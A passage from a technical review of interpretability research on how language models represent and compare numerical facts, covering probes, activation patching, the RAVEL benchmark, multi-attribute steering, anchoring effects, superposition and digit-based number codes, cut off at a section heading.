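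In every model, ranking entities by the individual numbers the model gave was more accurate than asking it to compare them directly. The smallest models were barely above chance on direct comparisons. Lehmann and colleagues tested three other cues that could explain the gap: which entity came first in the question, which was more popular, and which had a name that often occurs near words like "longest".

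These cues often point to the right answer, since famous mountains tend to be high. Lehmann and colleagues therefore built a set of questions in which each cue was right half the time, as were the model's own numbers, and all of these varied independently. For each cue, they divided the model's accuracy when the cue was right by its accuracy when the cue was wrong.

| Cue | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|
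| Order of the entities | Nearly 2 in Qwen3-1.7B; the strongest of the three cues in every model |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Association with words for large size | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers | Around 1.5 in the largest models |

For the smallest models, a simple regression on these three cues predicted the comparisons better than the models' own numbers did. Larger models relied more on their numbers, especially when the numbers were accurate. Models of every size used their numbers more consistently when asked to write out their reasoning first.

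The two studies don't contradict each other. El-Shangiti and colleagues fitted their directions only on comparisons the model had answered correctly, where it was most likely to have used the numbers. Their edits may also have been larger than the ordinary differences between two people. For attributes such as population, the popularity cue could matter too. If a population direction partly encodes fame, an edit along it could change a comparison by making a city seem more famous, without changing the population the model would state.

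### Swapping one attribute between entities

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL*, a benchmark for testing whether one attribute of an entity can be changed without changing the others. They replaced part of the entity's activation with the same part of another entity's activation, rather than shifting it by an arbitrary amount. This keeps the replaced part within the range of values that the model actually produces.

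To change the latitude of Paris to that of Tokyo, one runs the model on a prompt about Tokyo and saves the activation at the end of the name. One then runs it on a question about Paris and replaces only the part of the activation that is supposed to carry latitude. If the rows of $W$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this part, the new activation is

$$x_{\text{new}} = (I - W^\top W)\,x_{\text{Paris}} + W^\top W\,x_{\text{Tokyo}}.$$

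The benchmark's cause score is the share of questions about latitude where the answer changes to Tokyo's. Its isolation score is the share of questions about other attributes, such as language or longitude, where the answer for Paris stays the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing $W$ in Llama 2 7B. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains it to make the intended attribute change. Their own extension, multi-task DAS (MDAS), also trains it to keep the other attributes fixed. These are the scores in percent for the four numerical attributes, on cities and Nobel laureates that weren't in the training data:

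| Attribute | DAS, cause | DAS, isolation | MDAS, cause | MDAS, isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
| Year of Nobel Prize | 5.0 | 57.1 | 4.0 | 83.6 |
| Birth year | 2.3 | 72.7 | 2.0 | 85.2 |

Neither method works as intended for the two years. MDAS has an overall score of 43.6 for birth year, but leaving the activation alone would score about 47, because the unedited model already answers about 94% of the questions about laureates correctly. An overall score near 50 can mean almost no control, since the method with the highest score for birth year, 49.5, changes the year in only 0.3% of cases.

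These results are consistent with Heinzerling and Inui's, who could shift the model's birth-year answers in the right direction. The cause score requires the other person's exact year, so an answer of 1917 instead of 1918 counts as a failure. For latitude and longitude, Huang and colleagues accept answers within two degrees. Their training also treats each year as a separate category, although using the order of years would help with people who weren't in the training data. On new prompts about people in the training data, the cause score for MDAS rose to 27.4 for the year of the prize and 12.3 for birth year.

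Latitude and longitude were also hard to separate. Intervening on the DAS subspace for one changed the other, MDAS couldn't fully isolate them, and all five supervised methods had the same difficulty. The high isolation scores partly hide this because they average over five other attributes. An isolation score of 91.4 for latitude could mean that longitude changes in up to 43% of cases while the other four attributes never change.

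The natural correlation can't explain this difficulty, since latitude and longitude correlate at only 0.053 in Wikidata. A shared code for degrees could explain it, and so could a feature for the country or region. Copying "in Japan" from Tokyo to Paris would change both coordinates, even though neither predicts the other worldwide. Swapping latitude between cities in the same country could distinguish the two explanations, because a regional feature would then have little effect, while a shared code could still change both numbers.

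RAVEL counts any change to another attribute as a failure, but if an edit changed Paris's country to Japan, a consistent model should also change its continent to Asia. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that two attributes may not be fully separable in a model, in which case no method could score 100% on both measures.

Later benchmarks adapt the test to sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *SAEBench* (2025) trains a mask that chooses which features to copy from one city to another. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports scores of 0.698 for cause, 0.736 for isolation and 0.717 overall for one autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. These scores combine all the attributes, so they don't show how well the method works for numerical ones. *C²R* (2026), which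 trains autoencoders to use their features more consistently, reports about the same overall score with and without its method.

Comparing these scores requires some care. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that the default RAVEL data in SAEBench are specific to Gemma 2 2B. The paper also uses "disentangle" for the score that Huang and colleagues call isolation, and "isolation" for the combined score.

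### Making directions orthogonal

MDAS changes latitude and longitude with much less effect on other attributes than DAS does, but it makes the intended changes less reliably. Other methods try to prevent interference by making the directions for different attributes orthogonal (perpendicular). The studies below test this approach on behavioural traits, so their results may not carry over to numbers.

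Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, set each trait to a chosen level instead of adding a fixed amount. This requires measuring how much of the trait is already present, and overlapping directions distort that measurement.

In the earlier example of San Diego, the population is 3, but the value along $u_p = (1, 0)$ is 4.2 because the area direction, $u_a = (0.6, 0.8)$, overlaps with it. To set the population to 5, we would add 0.8, and the true population would be only 3.8. The orthogonal method first changes coordinates so that each attribute has its own axis. It then reads the population correctly as 3 and adds 2. In general, if the columns of $U$ are the overlapping directions, it writes

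$$x = r + Uz,$$

where $z$ holds the separate values and $r$ is the part of the activation outside the space that the directions span. It changes $z$ and leaves $r$ alone.

The new coordinates are orthogonal, but the change that reaches the model is still a multiple of $u_p$. Whether this affects the answer about area depends on the later layers. If they read area as the value along $u_a$, adding $2u_p$ raises it by 1.2. If they correct for the overlap, area doesn't change. An edit along (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to $u_a$, leaves area unchanged in the first case but lowers it in the second. The geometry of one layer can't show which edit has no side effects, so one has to test the model's answers after each edit.

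Ogasawara and colleagues tested pairs of traits in Llama 2 7B Chat, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.87. For pairs with strongly overlapping directions, they measured how much the score for one trait varied as they changed the other. The standard deviation of that score averaged 1.51 with ordinary steering and 0.83 with the orthogonal method. When they set the levels without orthogonal coordinates, it averaged 0.36 for the trait they set last and 0.98 for the trait they set first. The order doesn't matter with the orthogonal method, but it causes more interference than the other method does for the trait set last.

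Orthogonal coordinates also weakened control in some cases. With coordination set low, the method could move the power score over a range of 3.3 with orthogonal coordinates and 4.6 without them. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, it scored 78.5 with them and 84.0 without them, both above the unsteered model's 63.0. When Ogasawara and colleagues tried to make a model warmer and less sycophantic, warmth was 43.0 with the orthogonal method and 30.0 with ordinary steering, both below the unsteered model's 61.5. They had few training examples of warm responses that weren't sycophantic, so the two traits were hard to separate in the data as well as in the model.

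In *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the traits one shared subspace and each trait a subspace of its own. They start with all the subspaces orthogonal, then train a small network to set how much each dimension is used. This resembles the mixture of generic and specific directions that Heinzerling and Inui suggested for Llama 2 13B, except that here the researchers impose it.

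In an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, this method raised a TruthfulQA score from 27.5 to 34.9 and a score for refusing unsafe requests from 0.49 to 0.53. An older method that adds fixed directions raised the TruthfulQA score slightly more, to 36.5, but lowered the refusal score to 0.28. However, the newer method must learn its subspaces and weights from examples of each trait, while ordinary steering needs only a direction.

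## How other numbers in the prompt shift the reading and the answer

Patching changes a number inside the model directly, but an ordinary prompt may have a similar effect if it mentions other entities' numbers. Takagi and colleagues tested this with few-shot prompts, which put a few solved examples before the question.

### Sapporo after four other cities

One prompt in the study asks for the area of Sapporo, which is about 1,121 km². Four other questions come first, with their answers: the areas of Anaheim (131), Saanen (120), Yazd (131) and Gdynia (135). If these examples influence the model, its answer for Sapporo should depend on their mean of 129.

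Takagi and colleagues asked the same four Llama and Qwen models 1,000 questions about each of six attributes: birth year, death year, start of work, area, elevation and population. Each prompt contained up to eight examples in random order, all about the same attribute as the question but different entities. They discarded responses without a usable number, which made up less than 20% of the total.

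For each number of examples, they calculated the partial rank correlation

$$r(\text{answer},\ \text{mean of the examples} \mid \text{true value}).$$

Holding the true value fixed matters because most of the variation in the answers comes from real differences between cities. Suppose the answer is the true value plus 0.3 times the example mean plus noise with standard deviation 0.5. If the true value and the mean are independent and each have variance 1, the ordinary correlation between the answer and the mean is 0.26, but the partial correlation is 0.51.

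In all four models, the correlation rose steadily with the number of examples, and it was higher in the smaller models. Sorting the examples by size or removing the line breaks between them made no systematic difference. Using a wider range of values within each prompt lowered the correlation slightly, but it also makes the means more alike from prompt to prompt.

Like contamination, this correlation depends on noise, so it doesn't measure how far the answers move. Larger models usually know the facts better, so their answers should be less noisy, which would raise their correlations. Their correlations are lower instead, so the examples probably do move their answers less.

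### The reading at the final question mark

Takagi and colleagues then fitted PLS probes on questions without examples and applied them to prompts with eight examples, at the question mark that ends the last question. The probe's output there is its reading of the attribute, such as Sapporo's area. They calculated how closely this reading followed the example mean and how closely it followed the model's answer, again holding the true value fixed.

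The reading correlated more strongly with the examples than with the answer, and the gap was wider in the larger models. In Llama, the correlation with the examples rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then declined. In Qwen, it fell at first, rose slowly and had a second peak late in the network.

Takagi and colleagues conclude that larger models retrieve what they have memorised despite the disturbance, using nonlinear or high-dimensional mechanisms that a linear probe misses. But the wider gap may add little to the behavioural result. If the reading and the answer have nothing in common except the true value and the influence of the examples, then

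$$r(\text{reading}, \text{answer}) = r(\text{reading}, \text{mean}) \times r(\text{answer}, \text{mean}),$$

with the true value held fixed throughout. Suppose the reading correlates with the example mean at 0.6 in both a small and a large model, while the answer does so at 0.6 in the small one and 0.3 in the large one. The reading then correlates with the answer at 0.36 and 0.18, so the gap grows from 0.24 to 0.42. The larger model's answers depend less on the examples, and this alone widens the gap.

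The mechanism that protects the answer could also be linear. The activation at the question mark might carry both an estimate of Sapporo's area and the average of the examples, along directions that overlap. The probe would pick up some of each, because it was trained on prompts without examples and so never learned to exclude their average. Later layers could still read the estimate along a different direction, as in the earlier example of population and area. One could check this by fitting a new probe on prompts with many different sets of examples. If it predicted the model's answers well and followed the examples no more closely than those answers do, a linear mechanism would be enough to explain the result.

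The influence of the examples also takes up few dimensions. Takagi and colleagues found that the reading followed the examples most closely with far fewer PLS components than the number that best predicts the attribute itself. The examples may therefore shift a coarse representation of large or small without changing the finer distinctions.

### Examples as evidence

When a model's estimate of Sapporo's area is uncertain, the examples provide some evidence, although Takagi and colleagues call them irrelevant. Texts often list similar things together, such as towns in one canton or painters of one period. The examples also indicate the unit, which the question does not specify.

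A simple calculation shows how much weight they could deserve. Assume that the areas in a list vary around the list's own average with a standard deviation of 1, and that this average varies by the same amount from list to list. The model also has a memory of Sapporo's area, with an error whose standard deviation is 1 (poor memory) or 0.32 (good memory). If all these quantities are normally distributed, the most accurate estimate gives the example mean the following weight:

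| Number of examples | Weight with poor memory | Weight with good memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

The weight is larger when there are more examples and when memory is worse. Takagi and colleagues found the same two patterns, so neither requires a fault in how the model represents numbers. Using examples unrelated to the question would make the answers less accurate, but nothing in the prompt would show that they were unrelated.

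In the experiment, area examples precede area questions, and birth-year examples precede birth-year questions. The results show that context can move the reading of an attribute, but this could happen even if every attribute had a separate direction. They therefore do not show that different attributes share a direction.

### Examples about a different attribute

峰岸 and colleagues had already run a version with mixed attributes on Llama 3.1 8B. For instance, they gave the model a single example, the elevation of either Erie (223) or Aydın (65), and then asked when Otto Ohlendorf died. They kept the question fixed, varied the example, and correlated the example's number with the model's answer.

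They report that examples of birth years readily affected answers about death years, and vice versa. They suggest the cause may be the shared direction for numerical size that they had found with probes.

However, birth and death years are a poor pair for testing this. One person's birth in 1850 is reasonable evidence that the next person in the list also lived in the nineteenth century. The two attributes also have the same format, so the model could be copying digits from the example. Elevation and death year are a better pair, because Erie's elevation isn't evidence of when Ohlendorf died. If higher elevations consistently led to later death years, the model couldn't be inferring the period from the example, though it could still be copying digits.

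### Numbers from a slot machine

In psychology, anchoring is the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull a later estimate toward it. Studies of anchoring in language models often use numbers irrelevant to the question, so a shift in the answer is harder to explain as sensible use of evidence.

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) put sentences such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before 40 questions about quantities such as a pelican's weight. They asked each question up to 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. They counted a question as anchored if the difference between the two sets of answers was statistically significant and the answers changed by more than 20% on average. By this criterion, 67.5% of questions were anchored in Llama 3.2 1B, 29.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and 12.8% in GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model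 from 2024.

The trend with size resembles the one in Takagi and colleagues' experiment, but the measure counts an answer that moves away from 114 as much as one that moves towards it. Small models also give less stable answers, which increases the average change even if the number has no effect.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used a better control in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They took 100 questions from a public dataset of anchoring experiments and gave each a low and a high anchor. For one question, the correct answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. A sentence about a slot machine contains the anchor, and in the control prompt a string of X's with the same number of tokens replaces it. The model chooses among nine shuffled options, including the correct answer and both anchors.

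They then averaged the nine values, weighting each by the probability the model gives it, and compared the result with the control. The shifts below are fractions of the range between the lowest and highest options.

| Model | Low anchor | High anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.112 | +0.134 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.141 | +0.202 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.035 | +0.042 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −0.063 | +0.023 |

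All the shifts are towards the anchor. With answer options from 15 to 49 days, they are equivalent to between less than one day and about 7 days. A slot machine offers no information about the answer, so sensible use of evidence can't easily explain these shifts. Confidence still seems to matter. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them in which models with low confidence were susceptible to anchors even when they were accurate, while confident models could resist anchors even when they were wrong.

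The result also depends on the format. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shifted in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two options.

### Pathways inside the model

To find where the anchor has its effect, Owusu and colleagues treated the model as a network of attention heads and feed-forward steps joined by connections. Their procedure has four steps:

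1. Measure the anchor's effect as the change in the gap between the model's score for the correct option and its score for the anchor option.
2. Estimate how much each connection contributes to this change, and rank the connections.
3. Run the control prompt, keep the top-ranked connections as they are, and replace everything else with activations from the anchored prompt.
4. Measure how much of the control prompt's original gap this restores, for different numbers of connections.

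A summary score averages the share of the gap restored across circuit sizes, so it is highest when a small set of connections restores most of the gap. The best method scored between 0.915 and 0.971 across the four models and two anchors. Ranking whole components instead of connections scored at most 0.714.

The model processes low and high anchors through many of the same connections. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and connections selected with one anchor worked almost as well for the other, with scores of 0.933 to 0.981. This overlap could reflect a common direction for numerical size, but it could also come from copying. The anchor is one of the nine options, so the model could favour the option that repeats a number from the prompt. It could then use the same copying pathway for low and high anchors without representing their size. Leaving the exact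 anchor out of the options would test whether copying explains the overlap.

The important connections were concentrated in earlier layers in Llama and in middle to late layers in Qwen, which roughly agrees with the layer patterns that Takagi and colleagues found. The agreement is useful because the two groups used different prompts and methods. However, this study located connections that affect a choice, while Takagi and colleagues located activations that correlate with the examples.

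Huang, Bie and colleagues also patched activations in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found effects of the anchor only before the middle layers. They used just ten questions, all of which they had already classified as anchored.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured how far an anchor shifted the answers of six open models, and estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the probability of the output. Most of the models showed anchoring in their behaviour, but the anchor's estimated contribution varied between prompts and didn't always match the shift. A stronger shift therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the anchor itself contributed more.

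### Separating evidence, digits and a shared direction

A test of these explanations would vary the kind of number in the prompt and keep the question the same. Suppose the question asks for Sapporo's area in square kilometres, and the researcher compares prompts with small and large example values. The explanations predict different effects on the answer:

| Examples | Used as evidence | Copied digits | Shared direction for size |
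|---|---|---|---|
| Areas in square kilometres | Shift | Shift | Shift |
| The same areas in hectares | Same shift | Larger shift | Same shift |
| Elevations in metres | Almost none | Shift | Shift |
| The same elevations in kilometres | Almost none | Smaller shift | Same shift as in metres |

These predictions assume that the model converts units correctly. Elevations are almost useless as evidence because they barely correlate with area.

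The researcher should also run the test separately on cities whose areas the model gives correctly and consistently without examples. If the model uses examples only as evidence, the examples should barely change its answers for these cities.

Prompts can also differ in the source they give for a number. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses anchors 1.5 times too high or too low, and attributes the same numbers either to a random-number generator or to a "reliable reference source". A model should respond more to numbers from the reliable source if it uses them as evidence, and about equally to both if it copies digits.

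If elevation examples changed a model's answers about area, a shared direction in the activations would be only one possible cause. For that explanation to hold, the area probe's reading at the final question mark would also have to rise with the elevations. A researcher could then copy only the value along the area direction from a prompt with high elevations into one with low elevations. If this raised the answer by about as much as changing the examples does, most of the effect would come through that direction.

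## Why the representations come to overlap

Training might make a language model's directions for population and area overlap for several reasons. The model may save room by storing correlated facts together, use one code for the size of anything, or learn rarely stated facts mostly through commonly stated ones. All of these could happen in one model, but each would produce a different pattern of overlap.

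### More features than dimensions

In superposition, activations hold more features than they have dimensions. Some feature directions must then overlap, so a reading of one feature picks up part of the others, which researchers call interference. Llama 3 8B illustrates the pressure towards superposition, since its activations have 4,096 dimensions and its vocabulary has over 128,000 tokens (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*).

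Much of the earlier work treated interference as noise. If features are rare and unrelated, only a few are active at once, and a network can filter out the small disturbances they cause. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied correlated features instead, in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained autoencoders, small networks that compress an input into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. Each input was a list of ones and zeros recording which of 10,000 common words occur in a Wikipedia passage.

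The autoencoder gives word $i$ a direction $w_i$ in a space of $m$ dimensions and adds up the directions of the words that are present. It then estimates from this sum whether each word was there:

$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big).$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't, $b_i$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first term is the word's own signal, and the sum is the interference from all the other words.

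If the directions for "Christmas" and "December" have a positive dot product, "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas". This usually helps, because the words tend to occur together. "Christmas" on its own produces an estimate of about 0.2, when the correct value is 1. In 81% of the test passages that contain it, interference from the other words brings the estimate closer to 1. When related words appear without "Christmas", a negative $b_i$ and the ReLU suppress the false signal. Words connected with the Beatles depend even more on context. Their R² is near zero when they occur alone but above 0.5 in ordinary passages.

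### Tight bottlenecks and weight decay

The number of dimensions determines how much an autoencoder relies on correlations. In one experiment, Prieto and colleagues used 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle, like those between the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the features' directions formed a circle that mirrored the correlations. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and the ReLU filtered out the interference. With 12, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

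Real text gave a similar result. Words with related meanings clustered when $m$ was 200. The clusters were weaker at 800, but became stronger again when the researchers added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Filtering requires each of $d$ features to have a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to about $d$. The best linear compression into $m$ dimensions, which uses correlations, needs a total of only $m$. For 10,000 words and 800 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 800, so weight decay strongly favours the linear compression.

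### Compressing population and area

The same reasoning works for two numerical attributes. As an illustration, let $p$ and $a$ be the population and area of a place, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.574. Their principal components are

$$\frac{p+a}{\sqrt2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{p-a}{\sqrt2},$$

with variances of 1.574 and 0.426. The first measures how large the place is overall, and the second how populous it is for its area.

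A linear autoencoder with room for one number keeps the first component and drops the second. Its estimates of population and area are then both $0.5p + 0.5a$. For San Diego, with the earlier values $p = 3$ and $a = 2$, both estimates are 2.5. Interference from area adds 1 to the population estimate, which would otherwise be 1.5. On average the estimates are fairly accurate, with an R² of 0.79 for each attribute, but they now have a correlation of 1 with each other.

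Suppose the network instead keeps the second component at half its amplitude. This divides its variance by four, leaving 0.1065, and the correlation between the estimates becomes

$$\frac{1.574-0.1065}{1.574+0.1065} = 0.87.$$

R² is now 0.95 for both attributes, so a representation can be accurate and still exaggerate the correlation considerably. The errors are largest for places that don't fit the correlation. A crowded small town with $p = 1$ and $a = -1$ is represented as $p = 0.5$ and $a = -0.5$, while a place with $p = a$ is unaffected.

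Weight decay also shrinks the second component more than the first. If the network reproduces a component with variance $v$ at a fraction $g$ of its amplitude, the squared error is $v(1-g)^2$. With a weight penalty of $2cg$, the best $g$ is $1 - c/v$, or zero if that is negative. A penalty that halves the amplitude of the second component ($c = 0.213$) leaves the first at 86% and raises the correlation to 0.83.

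The calculation looks quite different for other pairs:

| Attributes | Natural correlation | Share of variance in the smaller component | Correlation after halving that component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year, start of work | 0.980 | 1% | 0.995 |
| Area, population | 0.574 | 21% | 0.87 |
| Latitude, population | −0.286 | 36% | −0.76 |
| Elevation, population | −0.093 | 45% | −0.66 |

Merging birth year with start of work loses almost no information, while merging elevation with population loses nearly half. Compression should therefore affect strongly correlated pairs first. It should also strengthen correlations without changing their sign.

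### Features that carry a value

The word experiments concern presence-coding features, which record whether something is present. Population is a value-coding feature, Prieto and colleagues' term for a real number that a linear model can read. They show that value-coding features can produce an orderly geometry even when the inputs are uncorrelated.

Researchers gave a small network pairs from the 1,000 most populous US cities and trained it to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one to the other. No pair appeared twice, so the data contained no pattern of cities occurring together. The network still learned coordinates. A linear probe predicted the positions of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell only from 98% to 93% when the researchers removed everything from its internal representations except the directions that carried the coordinates. When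 they removed those directions instead, accuracy fell to 22%. The network learned the coordinates because they were useful for the task, so finding a map inside a language model isn't evidence of compression.

The compression argument applies only partly to numerical attributes. The linear algebra doesn't require features to be ones and zeros, which is why the example with population and area works. But the word experiments didn't test the argument on attribute values, and Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is much simpler than a language model. An autoencoder has to reconstruct everything in its input, whereas a language model has to represent a town's area only when that helps to predict the text.

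It is also unclear how tight the bottleneck is. Eight attributes would fit easily into 4,096 dimensions if they didn't have to share the space with thousands of other features. The estimates that activations vary along only 10 to 70 dimensions suggest that space could be scarce, although the narrow spread could equally result from compression.

In the autoencoders, even words with an R² below 0.3 ended up near words with related meanings. Prieto and colleagues suggest that when the network can't represent a word accurately, it places the word according to the words that usually accompany it. A language model could similarly use a little-known town's population to roughly place its area. If so, overlap should be greater for obscure entities than for famous ones.

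The overlap should also shrink as activations get wider, unless larger models use the extra dimensions to represent more features. The scores for prompts that contain only a name don't show whether it shrinks, because the trend with model size differed between Llama and Qwen.

### A common scale for numbers

Editing one attribute in Llama 2 also changed unrelated ones. A shared code for magnitude could explain this, but compression of correlated facts can't easily do so. Most of the detailed evidence on such a code comes from numbers written in the prompt, which a model may represent differently from facts it has memorised.

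*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tested whether one linear probe could read both ordinary decimals such as 570 and scientific notation such as 5.7 × 10². A probe on Mistral 7B trained on both formats predicted the logarithm of the number with an R² above 0.998. A probe trained only on decimals scored 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation scored 0.34 on decimals.

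A probe could score this high even if the two notations didn't share a scale. If decimals moved the activation along one direction and scientific notation along another, the probe could add the two readings and be right about both. The moderate transfer suggests some sharing, but a probe trained on only one notation may also rely on a cue specific to that notation, such as the exponent. For numbers in real scientific papers, R² was only 0.51. The paper suggests that numbers with different roles, which presumably include dates, measurements and page numbers, may lie in different subspaces.

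In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared roles directly. They put the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order and other properties, and recorded the activation at the number. To measure how far two roles share a subspace, they found the main directions along which activations vary in one role, then calculated how much of the variance in the other role those directions capture. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics, this share was mostly below 0.2, but it reached 0.36 to 0.42 for the numbers before and after a given number.

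Hu and colleagues also looked for the combinations of dimensions that correlate most strongly between two roles, whether or not the roles use the same dimensions. These correlations were typically 0.80 to 0.90. They conclude that the numbers keep the same relations to one another in every role, but in separate subspaces that linear transformations can largely map onto each other.

The high correlations need to be compared with chance. Five sentences for each of nine numbers give 45 activations per role. If Hu and colleagues reduced these to 30 components, even unrelated sets of activations would correlate at around 0.8, compared with only about 0.4 for 10 components. A separate test with a proper baseline supports their conclusion better. After the best rotation and scaling, the arrangements of numbers differed by about 0.010 on average, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when the numbers were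 shuffled.

For numerical attributes, the location of the subspace matters more than its internal structure. If population and elevation had identical scales in perpendicular subspaces, a population probe would pick up nothing from the elevation scale, and editing one attribute would not change the other. The low overlap is therefore evidence against a single magnitude direction for all uses of a number, at least in this model and for numbers up to nine.

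Hu and colleagues also found that the direction for odd and even numbers was 88.8 degrees from the direction for magnitude, while the direction for prime and composite numbers was 68.8 degrees from it. They attribute the smaller angle to composite numbers becoming more common as numbers get larger. This looks like a small example of correlated features having overlapping directions, but the method could also produce it. They defined the prime-composite direction as the difference between the average activations for primes and composites. Composites are larger on average, so this difference includes some magnitude even if the model represents the two features completely separately.

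### Digits instead of sizes

A model might also represent a number by its digits. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) noticed that Llama 3 8B's addition errors were often multiples of 10 or 100. When the right answer was 833, the model was more likely to give 823 or 633 than 834. Errors in reading a single scale should instead produce answers close to 833.

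They then fitted a separate probe for each digit. For a digit $t$, the probe predicts a point on a circle,

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right),$$

so 9 is next to 0. Together, the probes recovered every digit of numbers up to 2,000 in 91% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. A single circle for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time.

To test whether the model uses these circles, researchers edited an early layer of Llama 3 8B while it added zero to a number. They moved a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds 5 to the digit and drops any carry, so changing the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model gave exactly the expected answer in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half, whereas a linear edit to the number's value succeeded less than 1% of the time.

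These results are compatible with a linear scale for magnitude. The probe that read both notations had a median error of about 2.3%, or roughly 9 for a number such as 375, so it was accurate enough to distinguish 375 from 3,750 but not from 376. Levy and Geva acknowledge that several representations may coexist. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* likewise found that models' judgements of how similar two integers are depended on both the number of differing digits and the difference in size. Context reduced this mixing but did not eliminate it.

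A shared digit code could affect any two attributes whose answers contain digits, but it wouldn't easily explain the side effects in Llama 2. The edits to that model tended to push other answers consistently up or down, whereas moving steadily around a digit's circle makes the number rise and then drop.

### Numbers with units

Attributes have units, so comparing lengths in different units is a closer test of a common scale. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The group includes Heinzerling and Inui, who had suggested a generic small-to-large subspace in 2024.

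If a model converted both lengths to a common scale, its preference should depend on the difference between them on that scale. If it used separate rules of thumb, its preference should depend on which number is larger and which unit is larger. Sasaki and colleagues measured preference by how much more probable the model found one answer than the other, then fitted regressions to it. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, where "nearly equal" means within a factor of about 1.6:

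| Information in the regression | R², all questions | R², nearly equal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Difference on a common scale | 0.690 | 0.022 |

The low scores for nearly equal lengths are expected, because the difference on a common scale barely varies there. The 0.763 is more informative, because a model that used an exact scale should barely favor either length, but this one strongly favored one over the other based on the number and the unit separately.

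Some of these preferences may have nothing to do with comparison, since a model could simply assign a higher probability to an answer in metres than to one in centimetres. However, accuracy also fell sharply for nearly equal lengths, and editing the parts of the activation that represent the differences in number and unit shifted the output in the expected direction.

This makes it unlikely that these models use one exact scale for every length, and even less likely that they use one for every attribute. The attributes could still share a rough common direction. The best evidence for this is the experiment in which probes trained on eight other attributes could rank places by area. However, the negative probe scores that Takagi and colleagues found suggest that not every attribute is represented along such a direction.

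### Related answers move together

Attributes could also become linked at the output, where the model scores possible next tokens. Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, gave Llama 3 models pairs of prompts such as "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of", with 10,000 different words in place of X. They fitted a linear function from the city scores to the country scores on half the words and tested it on the other half.

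The predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.89 for city and country and 0.55 for chief executive and company. Gender was only weakly linked to other attributes, except for jobs whose names reveal it. This pattern resembles what we would expect from compression, because attributes that go together in the world are more strongly linked. A common magnitude code has no obvious role here, since most of the answers are names.

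The links also affect what a model learns. When Peng and colleagues trained a model on the fact that someone lives in a particular city, the model also gave the right country 54% of the time, compared with under 1% by chance. But the linear function connected Indianapolis more strongly to India than to the United States, and a model that learned someone lived in Indianapolis then placed them in India. The scores can therefore correlate strongly overall even when some individual links are wrong.

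Peng and colleagues trace the links largely to the vectors for words in the vocabulary. They replaced the layers between input and output with one small feedforward network and trained it on cities paired with countries. The network then gave the right country for 98% of new examples. When they scrambled the pairs, matching Shanghai with Japan, for example, accuracy fell to 23%. Shanghai's vector apparently already has a relationship to China's that makes the correct link easier to learn.

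How far this applies to birth years and populations is uncertain. The closest cases in the study are sums such as X + 1 and X + 2, where the scores had a correlation of 0.93 but the links were mostly wrong. A high score for "3" as the answer to X + 1 mainly predicted a high score for "3" as the answer to X + 2. If years behave the same way, a model that learns a person's birth year might become more likely to give that year as their year of death.

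Common answers also had an advantage. After learning that someone lived in Helsinki, a model placed them in Sweden, even though Helsinki was more strongly linked to Finland. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Sweden being the more probable answer before the model was trained on the person.

### How often the text states each fact

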